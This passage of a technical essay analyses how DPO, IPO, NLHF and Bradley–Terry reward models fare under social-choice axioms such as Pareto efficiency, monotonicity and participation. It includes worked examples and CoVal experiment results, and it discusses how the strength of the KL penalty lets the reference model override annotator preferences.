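Fitting the same rankings with offline IPO, a relative of DPO that fits log probability ratios by least squares, wouldn't remove the inefficiency. Holliday and colleagues show that offline IPO uses a reward proportional to the total Borda score. That is a positively weighted sum of the points each annotator awards, so the policy is efficient if those points are people's real utilities. In this example, however, the points put risotto exactly halfway between best and worst, so the rewards are again evenly spaced.

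The Bradley–Terry reward does have the right form in one special case. Aouad and colleagues assume that utilities are linear in a response's features and that the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed with mean zero. They prove that the fitted reward is then proportional to a weighted average of annotators' utilities, with positive weights. An annotator's weight is the average variance of their answers, so people who are nearly indifferent count for more, and those with preferences so strong that their answers are almost certain count for very little.

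Efficiency therefore doesn't rule out favouring a response that lowers average utility. In an example close to one that Aouad and colleagues use, 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from a response, relative to an alternative, and 30% lose 10. The average loss is 2.3 units. But the 70% choose the response about 73% of the time and the 30% almost never do, so it wins 51% of comparisons and gets a slightly positive reward. Favouring it is efficient because the 70% would be worse off otherwise.

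The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward orders each pair correctly. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the response that most people prefer also has the higher average utility. In the linear case, under a further condition on the comparisons, the method then recovers the average utility up to a positive scale. Rescaling a reward has the same effect as changing β, so the resulting policies would be efficient at their distance from the reference model.

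Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 people simulated by GPT-4o-mini from survey answers. These simulated people's utilities need not be symmetric. The share of pairs on which the fitted reward disagreed with average utility fell from about 12% to 8%, and the angle between the fitted and true directions fell from 63° to 41°. This is a clear improvement, but a 41° angle is still far from recovering the average.

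### Reward models that share parameters

Everything so far assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. A real reward model calculates the reward from features of the response, so changing one response's reward changes others. Even the guarantee about probability ratios can then fail.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, much like training only the last layer of a reward model. They assume that each annotator also ranks responses by some weighted sum of the same features, so the model can represent any one annotator's ranking. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss, or with any of a broad class of convex losses, can still give the lower reward to a response that every annotator prefers. The proof assumes complete rankings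 from every annotator, so missing data isn't the cause.

A later paper explains the mechanism with a single annotator. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, limit the length of the weight vector and place two of three responses very close together. Here is their example with specific numbers:

- Response a has features (1, 0).
- Response b has features (0, 0).
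- Response c has features (−0.01, 0.01).

The annotator's utility is half the first feature plus the second, which gives 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.005 for c, so the annotator prefers c to b. Suppose the fitted weight vector must have length one. Most of the loss comes from the two comparisons with a, and putting nearly all the weight on the first feature reduces it most. The optimal weights are about (1, 0.004). They give b a reward of 0 and c a reward of about −0.01, so training would lower the odds of c against b.

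Disagreement between annotators can keep the weights small even without an explicit limit on their length. If one annotator prefers a to b and another prefers b to a, the loss penalizes a large gap in either direction. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the result to a finite budget. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, have the most influence on how this budget is allocated, while a unanimous preference between two similar responses may have almost no influence.

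A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the axiom can fail for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. As the model becomes more flexible, the counterexample needs more responses. They conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and transformers of fixed size.

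These theorems show that failures are possible, but not that they are common or large. The proofs depend on pairs of nearly identical responses, whose rewards barely differ. In the one-annotator example, the wrong order at β = 0.1 would raise the odds of b against c by only about 10%. I would take the problem more seriously if a trained reward model were shown to put clearly different responses in the wrong order despite unanimous preference, but neither paper reports such a case.

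Unanimity is also unusual among large groups of annotators. Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom matters more when the voters are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. In that method, developed by Anthropic, a model judges responses against a list of principles. If the two voters are helpfulness and harmlessness, violating the axiom means a response that is both less helpful and more harmful can have the higher reward.

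### Restoring the guarantee

Ge and colleagues restore the axiom by replacing the loss with a voting rule. The rule first discards every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference or that no set of feature weights could produce. At least one ranking always remains, since each annotator's own ranking passes both tests. The rule then fills the places from the top down, giving each place to the response with the most majority wins among those that can still occupy it. Developers can compute the result by solving small linear programs, whose number grows with the square of the number of responses.

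Majority wins alone would not be enough without the unanimity requirement. Ge and colleagues prove that when rewards must be linear, any rule of this kind that uses only the majority preference on each pair can violate the Pareto axiom.

Their rule returns a ranking, but KL-regularized training needs numerical values. Many sets of weights produce the same ranking. Multiplying every weight by ten, for example, preserves the ranking but has the same effect on training as dividing β by ten. The rule therefore determines the order of the probability ratios but not how far the policy should move from the reference.

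Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss and change the data. For linear rewards, a comparison matters only through the difference between the two responses' features. They prove that the optimal reward respects every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody compared, if these differences cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and at least two voters differ.

The proof shows why even coverage helps. When no direction is over-represented, turning the fitted weights towards a voter's own weights without changing the fitted weights' length always reduces that voter's loss. Suppose the fitted weights gave the wrong order for some direction that all voters favour. We could then add just enough of that direction to reverse the sign of the reward gap while keeping its size. This would turn the weights towards every voter at once and leave their length unchanged. Every voter's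 loss would fall, so the original weights couldn't have been optimal.

Both conditions matter. If lengths vary with direction, the Bradley–Terry loss can violate the axiom even when directions are uniform. Developers can easily make lengths equal by dividing each feature difference by its length before computing the loss. Uniform directions are much harder to achieve. Aouad and colleagues represented responses with a model that has 2,880 features, and no realistic collection of comparisons comes close to covering every direction in a space that large. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the data or collecting comparisons in neglected directions, but leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

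Both repairs address only the reward. Even with a perfectly fitted reward, a reference model that strongly favours the worse response can leave that response more probable than the better one.

### A rule without a reference

Kim and colleagues avoid this last problem by leaving the reference out of their rule. For each response y, they find its worst result against any other response,

u(y) = the smallest value of P(y ≻ z) over all z ≠ y,

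and make the probability of y proportional to u(y). The number u(y) is an upper limit on the share of people who rank y first, since everyone who does would choose it in every comparison. The rule aims to give each response a probability close to its share of first places, which pairwise comparisons alone don't reveal.

If everyone prefers a to b, then u(b) = 0 and the policy gives b zero probability. In the example with two annotators, u is 0.5 for a, 0 for b and 0.5 for c. The policy is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which in this case matches the shares of first places. Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies the Pareto axiom in the form π(a) ≥ π(b). Equality is possible, because both probabilities are zero if everyone also prefers some third response to a.

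They report that unregularized RLHF and NLHF also satisfy the axiom, so the penalty causes final probabilities to violate it. But their own rule represents minorities in proportion, so it recommends more films that most people like less. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, its choices beat a randomly selected film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF without a penalty.

It also needs a set of responses to compare. Almost any language model response could be reworded in a way that everyone would slightly prefer, so whether it keeps any probability could depend on whether someone included the better wording in the set.

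Developers could get the strict guarantee and still use a reference by deleting unanimously rejected responses before training. In the example, deleting b and rescaling the reference would give a and c probabilities of 0.5 each, and training would keep them there because annotators are evenly split between the two. But if one annotator in a thousand preferred b to a, b would not be deleted and would end with a probability of about 0.55 at β = 1. Under the rule of Kim and colleagues, that one preference could give b a probability of only about 0.001.

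## What happens when an annotator raises a response or a new one joins

The Pareto axiom tests a policy against one fixed set of preferences, while monotonicity compares the policies before and after an annotator ranks a response higher, with the reference model unchanged.

The axiom constrains only the direction in which a response's probability changes, not how high it ends up. In the earlier example, with reference odds of 1,000 to 1 against a, the probability of a was 0.9% when nine out of ten annotators supported it. With eight supporters it would be 0.4%, so the ninth raises it and monotonicity holds, even though the model almost never gives the response that most people want. A rule that ignored the annotators and always returned the reference model would also satisfy the axiom.

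Monotonicity therefore does not limit how strong a status quo can be. But it would be odd to say that a method learns from people's preferences if an annotator ranking a response higher could make that response less likely, as can happen with NLHF.

### Why DPO is monotonic at every KL weight

When an annotator moves x above y, the record gains a win for x over y and loses a win for y over x. Ritesh Noothigattu, Dominik Peters and Ariel Procaccia showed in 2020 that, in the Bradley–Terry model, each of these changes raises or leaves unchanged the strength of x relative to every other response.

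Suppose we add a little evidence that x beats y. The rewards then shift until each response's expected wins match its actual wins again. A third response z has the same record as before, so its reward must shift by a weighted average of the shifts of the responses that people compared it with. An average lies between the smallest and largest of its terms, so no reward rises more than x's or falls more than y's.

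Holliday and colleagues combine this theorem with the formula for the policy, which we can write as

π(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ (ρ(z)/ρ(x)) × (s(z)/s(x))^(1/β)),

where the sum runs over every response z other than x. The reference and β don't change when an annotator moves x up. Each ratio s(z)/s(x) stays the same or falls, so the denominator can't grow and π(x) can't fall. This works for any reference that gives every response some probability.

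### How a promotion can backfire in NLHF

With only two responses, NLHF is monotonic too, because the opponent's policy drops out of the formula. With three, the result can go the wrong way. Suppose seven annotators rank the dishes as follows:

- two rank lasagne, curry, risotto
- two rank curry, risotto, lasagne
- two rank risotto, lasagne, curry
- one ranks curry, lasagne, risotto

Lasagne beats curry by 4 to 3, curry beats risotto by 5 to 2, and risotto beats lasagne by 4 to 3. If the last annotator moves lasagne above curry, lasagne's lead over curry grows to 5 to 2 and the other two contests stay the same. The table gives the NLHF probability of lasagne when the reference is uniform.

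| KL weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| τ close to 0 | 60% | 43% |
| τ = 0.01 | 59% | 45% |
| τ = 0.2 | 36% | 42% |

At low τ, lasagne loses about a quarter of its probability because an annotator raised it. In NLHF, a policy competes against a copy of itself. When lasagne beats curry by a larger margin, both players choose curry less often. That helps risotto, which loses to curry but beats lasagne, so risotto gains most of the probability that the other two lose.

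Peter Fishburn described this problem for maximal lotteries in 1984, and Kim and colleagues noted it for NLHF without a penalty. Holliday and colleagues worked out how strong the penalty must be to prevent it. NLHF satisfies monotonicity on all profiles if and only if τ is at least 3/8. If every annotator ranks all the responses, with or without ties, the threshold is 1/8. They checked all their proofs by computer in Lean.

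### Where 3/8 and 1/8 come from

Write m(x, y) for the majority margin of x over y, which is P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x) and lies between −1 and 1. For three responses, Holliday and colleagues give an exact formula for the change in π(x) when x gains on y. For a small gain, it simplifies to a short condition. The probability of x falls when

τ < D × π(x) × π(z) / 2, where D = m(x, y) + m(y, z) + m(z, x).

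D is the sum of the margins around the loop from x to y to z and back to x. It is large when majorities form a cycle.

The first threshold follows from the fact that π(x) × π(z) can't exceed 1/4. The product approaches 1/4 when x and z each have almost half the probability and y has almost none. A fall is therefore possible only if τ is below D/8.

The second limit is on D. In any one person's ranking, at most two of the statements "x above y", "y above z" and "z above x" can be true, so that person contributes at most 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The average over annotators therefore can't exceed 1 either, which gives a threshold of 1/8. If annotators don't compare every pair, D can reach 3. One group might compare only x with y and favour x, a second only y with z and favour y, and a third only z with x and favour z. Nobody contradicts themselves, but all three margins equal 1, which raises the threshold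 to 3/8. Preference data often consist of separate pairs judged by different people, so 3/8 is usually the relevant threshold.

The general proof covers any number of responses, and three are enough to produce a violation at every τ below the threshold.

Munos and colleagues tried τ = 0.02, 0.01, 0.008 and 0.005, and reported results for 0.008, about a sixteenth of the lower threshold. Raising τ enough to guarantee monotonicity in NLHF would have made the reference much harder to overturn. In a choice between two responses, a unanimous preference multiplies the reference odds by e^(1/(2τ)), which is about 55 at τ = 1/8 and only 3.8 at τ = 3/8. At either value, a reference that favoured b by 100 to 1 would prevail even if every annotator preferred the other response.

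The thresholds are worst cases, so a particular profile may be safe at a much lower τ. But real violations occur near the values used in practice. For one CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues took reference probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B, which put 96% on the second of four candidate responses and 4% on the fourth. At τ = 0.01, NLHF gave the fourth response a probability of 0.594. When they moved that response up in one annotator's ranking, its probability fell to 0.448.

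The direction of the change does not depend on the lopsided reference. With equal reference probabilities, similar edits to two other CoVal profiles lowered a response's probability from 0.729 to 0.533 in one and from 0.753 to 0.587 in the other. These failures come from the game between the two policies, so replacing the reference with a uniform one would not remove them.

### When a new annotator joins

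Monotonicity assumes a fixed group of annotators, while two related axioms cover what happens when a new annotator joins. Positive involvement requires that a response's probability not fall if the new annotator ranks it above all others, and negative involvement requires that it not rise if they rank the response below all others.

Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF violates both axioms at every τ, and that DPO violates both at every β. A few annotators are enough to show this for NLHF. Suppose two people rank four responses in the order a, c, b, d, and a third joins with the ranking a, d, b, c. With a uniform reference, a becomes less likely, even though all three people rank it first. The third person makes preferences among the other three responses more evenly split, and NLHF then gives those responses slightly more probability in total. In this example, a loses at most about one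 percentage point. In a CoVal profile of six annotators, also with a uniform reference, adding the one who ranked a first cut a's probability from 0.235 to 0.038 at τ = 0.01.

The DPO result is more surprising, because DPO is monotonic and its rewards follow the Borda order. Under the Borda count, a newcomer who ranks lasagne first gives it more points than any other dish, so lasagne can only gain ground. The proof for DPO starts with three annotators, restated here with dishes:

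- lasagne, risotto, curry
- risotto, lasagne, curry
- risotto, curry, lasagne

A fourth annotator joins with the ranking lasagne, curry, risotto. These are the fitted strengths, with curry set to 1:

| | Lasagne | Curry | Risotto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three annotators | 3.14 | 1 | 9.88 |
| Four annotators | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Lasagne gains a great deal on risotto, but it loses a little ground to curry, although the newcomer prefers lasagne to curry.

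The loss comes from indirect evidence. Among the first three annotators, lasagne beat curry two times out of three, or 67%. The model predicted 76% because curry had also lost every comparison with risotto, which made it look weaker than its record against lasagne suggested. The fourth annotator ranked curry above risotto, which made curry look less weak and lowered the model's prediction for lasagne against curry to 75%.

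In every DPO violation, the newcomer's comparisons among the other responses hurt their favourite. Their comparisons between the favourite and the other responses can't hurt it, by the same theorem that makes DPO monotonic. When an existing annotator moves one response up, the order of the others stays the same, so none of the comparisons that could hurt the raised response change.

### Why the reference matters so much here

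The reference determines whether lasagne's large gain on risotto outweighs its small loss to curry. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, risotto has nearly all the probability before the fourth annotator joins, and lasagne rises from 0.001% to 50% when they do.

Now suppose the reference makes curry 75,000 times as likely as lasagne and gives risotto a probability of 10⁻¹³. Risotto's strength no longer matters, and the policy's probability is split between lasagne and curry. DPO takes the ratio of lasagne's strength to curry's and raises it to the tenth power, which gives about 94,000 before the newcomer joins and 59,000 afterwards. Lasagne's probability falls from 56% to 44%, so curry becomes the more likely answer even though the newcomer ranks lasagne first.

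This reference looks artificial, but the base models' probabilities for CoVal responses are often more lopsided. For one prompt, Holliday and colleagues used a Mistral-Nemo reference that assigned almost all the probability to the third response and about 10⁻¹⁴ to response b. At β = 0.1, adding an annotator who ranked b first cut b's probability from 0.874 to 0.268. If a single rival held the rest of the probability, a fall of only about a quarter in b's strength relative to that rival would produce this change.

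In their largest example, by contrast, adding an annotator who ranked b last raised b's probability from 0.069 to 0.999. The reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, strongly favoured b. Since all the new annotator's comparisons involving b counted against it, the rise must have come from how the annotator ranked the other responses, which weakened b's competition.

With a uniform reference, Holliday and colleagues found only negligible DPO violations in the CoVal data. They explain that the power of ten usually gives one response nearly all the probability, so one new annotator can't change much. A concentrated reference can offset the strongest response's lead and leave two others almost tied, so that small changes in strength matter. They also tried less extreme references by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling, which reduces odds of a million to one to a thousand to one. Every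 kind of violation still occurred, though some became smaller.

NLHF fails badly on some real profiles regardless of the reference. DPO can fail in theory at every β, but in this data its failures were large only when the reference gave some responses much higher probability than others. A status quo that merely required a larger majority would not have this effect. The reference also determines which contests between responses count, and a new annotator's preferences in those contests may matter more than their first choice.

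### How often it happens

To measure how common these failures are, Holliday and colleagues tested all 1,399 CoVal profiles from 1,078 prompts. Some prompts have two profiles because people gave both "world rankings" and "personal rankings". For the reference, they computed the probability that Qwen2.5, Qwen3 or Mistral-Nemo would write each full response after the prompt, then rescaled the four probabilities to sum to one.

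In many profiles, no single annotator affects the outcome, so no violation can appear. The main results therefore cover only profiles that are sensitive to one annotator. For monotonicity, moving one response up or down in one ranking must change its probability by at least 0.01. For involvement, removing one annotator must change the probability of their first- or last-ranked response by at least 0.01. Between 13 and 332 profiles qualified, depending on the model, method and KL weight. The table gives the number of those profiles with a violation of at least 0.01.

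| Method and axiom | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, monotonicity, τ = 0.01 | 14 of 211 (6.6%) | 8 of 171 (4.7%) | 6 of 172 (3.5%) |
| NLHF, monotonicity, τ = 0.05 | 0 of 126 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 89 |
| NLHF, involvement, τ = 0.01 | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 6 of 110 (5.5%) | 5 of 123 (4.1%) |
| DPO, involvement, β = 0.01 | 1 of 198 (0.5%) | 3 of 162 (1.9%) | 1 of 176 (0.6%) |
| DPO, involvement, β = 0.1 | 22 of 158 (13.9%) | 16 of 105 (15.2%) | 21 of 107 (19.6%) |
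| DPO, involvement, β = 0.5 | 18 of 85 (21.2%) | 15 of 68 (22.1%) | 12 of 67 (17.9%) |
| DPO, involvement, β = 5 | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 1 of 13 (7.7%) | 1 of 30 (3.3%) |

NLHF's monotonicity violations disappear at τ = 0.05, well below the theoretical threshold of 0.125. Its involvement violations also become very rare at that value, with one across the three models.

DPO's violations are most frequent at intermediate values of β, including the common default of 0.1. At β = 0.01, the annotators' preferences usually outweigh the reference, and at β = 5 they barely shift the policy away from it. Between these values, their influence is more balanced.

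When violations occur, the median change is mostly between 0.05 and 0.1, which is a lot for one person in an average group of about 17.

The same counts are a much smaller share of all profiles. DPO at β = 0.1 violates involvement in 1.2–1.7% of the 1,320 profiles to which its formula applies, and NLHF at τ = 0.01 violates monotonicity in 0.4–1.0% of all 1,399. Even these figures overstate the risk from a typical newcomer, because a profile counts as a violation if any one of its annotators causes one.

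### The check against trained models

These numbers come from formulas, so they might not match the results of real training. To check, Holliday and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on each profile where the DPO formula predicted a noticeable change from the reference. They trained 154 adapters for Qwen2.5, 167 for Qwen3 and 199 for Mistral-Nemo.

The trained models reproduced 65 of the 67 involvement violations that the formula predicted, which is strong evidence that the failures come from DPO itself and not from the abstraction.

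But training on one profile at a time is an easy case. When the same researchers trained a single Qwen2.5 adapter on all 154 profiles together, its probabilities deviated more from the formula. Large training runs mix thousands of prompts, and the prompts' effects on one another might hide violations or create new ones.

For NLHF, the researchers trained with Nash-MD. Monotonicity and involvement violations were again infrequent and mostly small, but they often didn't appear where the formula predicted them. This could be good for anyone using Nash-MD, but it also weakens the case for choosing it because of theorems about NLHF, since the trained model may not have the properties those theorems establish.

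### Does the penalty improve NLHF or not?

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* (ICML 2026) is more favourable to this family of methods. It proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, also called the maximal lottery, and that the Borda count still fails key axioms when regularized. It therefore recommends algorithms based on the von Neumann winner over the standard RLHF objective.

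Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, list axioms for the regularized equilibrium and credit them to work by Korkmaz, which is probably the same paper. There are four, and how far they hold depends on the penalty:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the choice between some options doesn't depend on people's views of others.
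- Population consistency: if two groups separately produce the same policy, the combined group produces it too.
- A regularized version of the Pareto axiom.
- Approximate strategy-proofness: an annotator can gain only a little by misreporting their preferences.

NLHF satisfies population consistency. If two groups each lead to the policy π, then the win rates against π in the combined group are averages of the win rates in the two groups, so π still solves the NLHF equation. DPO also satisfies population consistency, so this axiom gives no reason to prefer NLHF. If both groups lead to the same policy under DPO, they have the same fitted rewards, and those rewards also fit the combined data best.

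The von Neumann winner, also called a maximal lottery, satisfies population consistency and independence of irrelevant alternatives without the penalty, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). It also satisfies clone consistency, which limits the effect of adding near-copies of an option. The penalty's clearest improvement is probably that it limits any one annotator's influence.

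Ma and colleagues give a general bound on how far a regularized equilibrium can move when the margins change. For the KL penalty, it implies that one of n annotators can shift at most 1/(2τn) of the probability by changing their ranking. With τ = 0.01 and 1,000 annotators, this is 5%. With 17 annotators at the same τ, the bound exceeds 100% and so doesn't limit the shift, which is consistent with the large effects in the CoVal examples.

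The two papers are compatible, and their results on monotonicity agree. The equilibrium violates monotonicity without a penalty but satisfies it with a large enough one. No penalty makes it satisfy involvement. The papers differ mainly in which axioms they treat as important. Holliday and colleagues accept that an elegant set of axioms singles out maximal lotteries, but they don't find those axioms clearly more compelling than monotonicity.

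Whether Borda satisfies monotonicity and involvement also depends on how it is regularized. DPO is monotonic but fails involvement. The earlier rule with the factor exp(cB(y)), which uses total Borda scores, satisfies both. Still, any Borda-like rule can let a third option affect how two others compare, as DPO did in the two-annotator example.

Axioms also don't cover everything people want from a method. Halpern and colleagues report that NLHF achieves optimal welfare guarantees, which limit how much average utility a method can lose when it learns only from comparisons. A developer could reasonably accept an occasional monotonicity failure in exchange.

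### Do rare violations matter?

Holliday and Eric Pacuit described two attitudes to this question in 2021. One is that a violation is a serious problem only if it happens often enough. The other is that even a rare violation is a sign that the method chooses winners on a mistaken principle, which casts doubt on its other choices too. Holliday and colleagues think the violations should make people humbler about how well DPO and NLHF align models with preferences, but they don't go as far as the second view and call either method misconceived.

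They also defend counting only the sensitive profiles, arguing that a low rate of violations is hardly reassuring if it is low only because individual annotators rarely affect the result. This is a fair way to judge whether a method responds sensibly to the people who do affect it. The share of all profiles is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many prompts will have a worse result.

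A larger panel doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends only on the share of annotators with each ranking. Suppose each of the seven annotators in the dinner example were replaced by 100 people with the same ranking. If the last 100 all moved lasagne above curry, lasagne's probability in the limit as τ approaches zero would still fall from 60% to 43%. One person in 700 would have little effect, but a whole group that raised a response could lower its probability.

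This matters more than the single-annotator cases suggest, because developers sometimes recruit more people from a community whose views the data underrepresent. Even if those people mostly rank b first, DPO with a concentrated reference could make b less likely, the opposite of what the developers would expect. They would notice only if they trained the model both with and without the new annotators' data.

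For DPO, the way developers collect comparisons can prevent this. If every comparison from the new annotators includes b and they always prefer it, b can't lose probability. The risk arises when they also compare the other responses with each other, as they do in full rankings and may do when each person makes several comparisons. Leaving out those extra comparisons would protect b but discard information about what people want.

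Changing the rule would avoid this trade-off. Holliday and colleagues propose Borda-IPO, which computes every response's total Borda score in one pass over the data, then trains the log probability ratios to differ by c times the difference in scores. The resulting exp(cB) rule satisfies monotonicity and both involvement axioms.

Ordinary offline IPO can make a response less likely when a new annotator who ranks it first joins, because it divides the scores by the number of annotators. Suppose all current annotators rank x, z, y, so that x leads y by two points per person. A newcomer who ranks x, y, z gives x a lead of only one point over y, which lowers the average lead. If the reference model gives z almost no probability, x becomes less likely even though everyone ranks it first.

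Borda-IPO avoids this by summing scores. The reference then loses influence as more annotators join, so developers would have to account for the panel's size when choosing c.

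## How strong the default is, what it costs and who sets it

Unlike Borda-IPO, DPO gives a large panel no more influence than a small one, so the strength of its default depends on the reference probabilities and β.

### Why the odds are so large

Small differences in token probability compound over a long response. If each token of one 300-token response is 10% more probable than the matching token of another, the first response is 1.1^300, or about 2.6 trillion, times as probable.

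The table uses three reference distributions Holliday and colleagues report for CoVal prompts. Each row pairs the response the reference model favours with one challenger. The row gives the share of annotators who would have to prefer the challenger to make it the more likely of the two, if people compared only that pair.

| Reference and challenger | Odds against | DPO, β = 0.01 | DPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.1 | NLHF, τ = 0.008 |
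|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, second most likely | 22 to 1 | 51% | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5, least likely | 6 × 10⁹ to 1 | 56% | 76% | 90% | 68% |
| Mistral-Nemo, first prompt, second most likely | 3 × 10⁶ to 1 | 54% | 68% | 82% | 62% |
| Mistral-Nemo, first prompt, least likely | 2 × 10¹⁸ to 1 | 60% | 89% | 98.5% | 84% |
| Mistral-Nemo, second prompt, second most likely | 1 × 10²⁰ to 1 | 61% | 91% | 99.0% | 87% |
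| Mistral-Nemo, second prompt, least likely | 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 | 64% | 95% | 99.7% | 97% |

At β = 0.01, agreement among fewer than two thirds of annotators would be enough to overturn any of these defaults. At β = 0.1, some of them would remain in place despite almost any real disagreement. In NLHF, if τ rose only from 0.008 to 0.01, the last challenger could not displace the default even if every annotator preferred it.

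These prompts illustrate axiom violations, so they may not be typical, but the full dataset shows the same pattern. At β = 0.1, the DPO formula moves at least 1% of the probability in only 12–15% of the 1,320 profiles, depending on the model. In the rest, the annotators' preferences barely change the reference. Some annotators presumably agreed with it, but if the reference were unrelated to people's preferences, its most probable candidate of the four would match their favourite only about a quarter of the time.

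Some developers reduce the effect of length by changing the loss. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains OLMo 2, an open model, with a version of DPO that divides each response's log probability ratio by its number of tokens and sets β = 5. For two responses of 300 tokens, this is the same as ordinary DPO with β = 5/300, or about 0.017, so the penalty is much lighter than β = 5 would be in ordinary DPO. The majority needed then depends on the average difference per token. In the example with a 10% difference, the less probable response needs a 62% majority at any length. Under ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, it would need 62% at 50 tokens and 95% at 300.

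Temperature smoothing flattens the reference directly. The square-root version that Holliday and colleagues tried lowers the required majority exactly as much as halving β does, so the β = 0.05 column also applies to β = 0.1 with a smoothed reference. Smoothing produces a less extreme policy than halving β because it leaves the annotators' factor unchanged. Smoothing is harmless over four candidates, but over all possible strings it would make gibberish more probable along with unusual good answers.

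### The weights developers use

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) measured how often the default outweighs the learned reward in real training. They applied DPO to a fine-tuned Mistral-7B using 64,000 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored. On held-out pairs, they checked how often the better answer had the higher implicit reward, β log(π/ρ), and how often it had the higher probability. The last column gives a length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares the model's answers with GPT-4's own.

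| β | Better answer has higher reward | Better answer is more probable | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 43.5% | 7.57 |
| 0.1 | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.03 |
| 0.05 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 13.29 |
| 0.02 | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.06 |
| 0.01 | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.25 |
| 0.005 | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.36 |

At β = 0.1, the value used for the open models Zephyr and Tulu 2, training moved the probabilities in the right direction for at least 22% of the pairs but still left the worse answer more probable. Lowering β corrected more of these pairs but eventually made the answers worse. When training started from Tulu 2, β = 0.02 worked best, β = 0.01 scored below Tulu 2 itself, and β = 0.005 produced degenerate text. The range of β between a default that overrides most preferences and one too weak to protect the model can therefore be quite narrow.

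Developers have gone furthest in dropping the penalty when they train on verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as systems that omit it, and explain that it slows training and may not improve results. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the divergence from the reference grew gradually during reinforcement learning of its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Developers may also drop the penalty to save memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics problems whose developers removed the reference because two H100 GPUs did not have enough memory for both it and the model being trained.

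Others keep a small weight on the KL penalty, many of them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for verifiable rewards and treats 1 as a stress test. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses 0.001 for language models on grade-school mathematics. It uses 0.04 in its smaller experiments, where GRPO collapsed without the penalty when rewards were sparse. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to assist peer review, uses 0.1.

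Even these weights usually leave little of the default when answers are graded pass or fail. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, shows that with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of passing by e^(1/β) on every prompt. That factor is about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and 70 billion at β = 0.04. GRPO often rescales rewards by their spread within each group, so its effective weight will differ somewhat.

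Ackermann and colleagues warn, however, that dropping the penalty in preference training encourages models to exploit errors in a reward model or an AI judge. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still include it. The penalty therefore remains the default mainly for tasks where people disagree about what a good answer is.

A published β isn't enough to determine how strongly the default influenced a model, because the learning rate and the length of training also affect how far the model moves. The DPO loss isn't enough either. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out that the loss depends only on β multiplied by the margin between two log probability ratios. Two runs can therefore have the same loss even if one has moved several times farther from the reference.

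### What people lose within the limit

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang study how well methods use the movement that the penalty allows. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses a over b with the probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))) used earlier. They compare the average utility of a method's policy with the highest average utility that any policy could achieve within the same KL divergence from the reference. The method's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the highest utility to the achieved utility, given unlimited data.

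Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose η = 5, 2.5% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, and the other 97.5% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. People then split almost evenly on every pair, even though a's average utility is about two and a half times that of any other response. Single comparisons from different people can't reveal this difference, because each person's choice counts equally even if one cares a hundred times as much as another.

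For NLHF, the distortion is at most

η / (4σ(η) − 2),

which is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.5 at η = 5 and 5 at η = 10. It approaches η/2 as η grows. No method can guarantee less when each person makes one comparison. The proof is short. Write U for average utility. For any two policies π and π′, the curve of the logistic function implies that

P(π ≻ π′) − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) U(π) − (σ(η) − 1/2) U(π′).

Let π be the NLHF policy and π′ the best policy within the limit. Since π is an equilibrium, it wins at least half its comparisons with every permitted policy, including π′. The left side is therefore at least zero, and rearranging gives the bound. The argument holds for any reference the developers choose.

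RLHF and DPO have no such protection, and their loss can grow exponentially with η. In a numerical example based on the three-response construction from the paper's proof, η = 10 and one person in a thousand belongs to a minority.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to the minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility to everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.0999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share who prefer it to c | 0.06% | 0.10% | – |
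| Reference probability | almost 1/2 | almost 1/2 | almost 0 |

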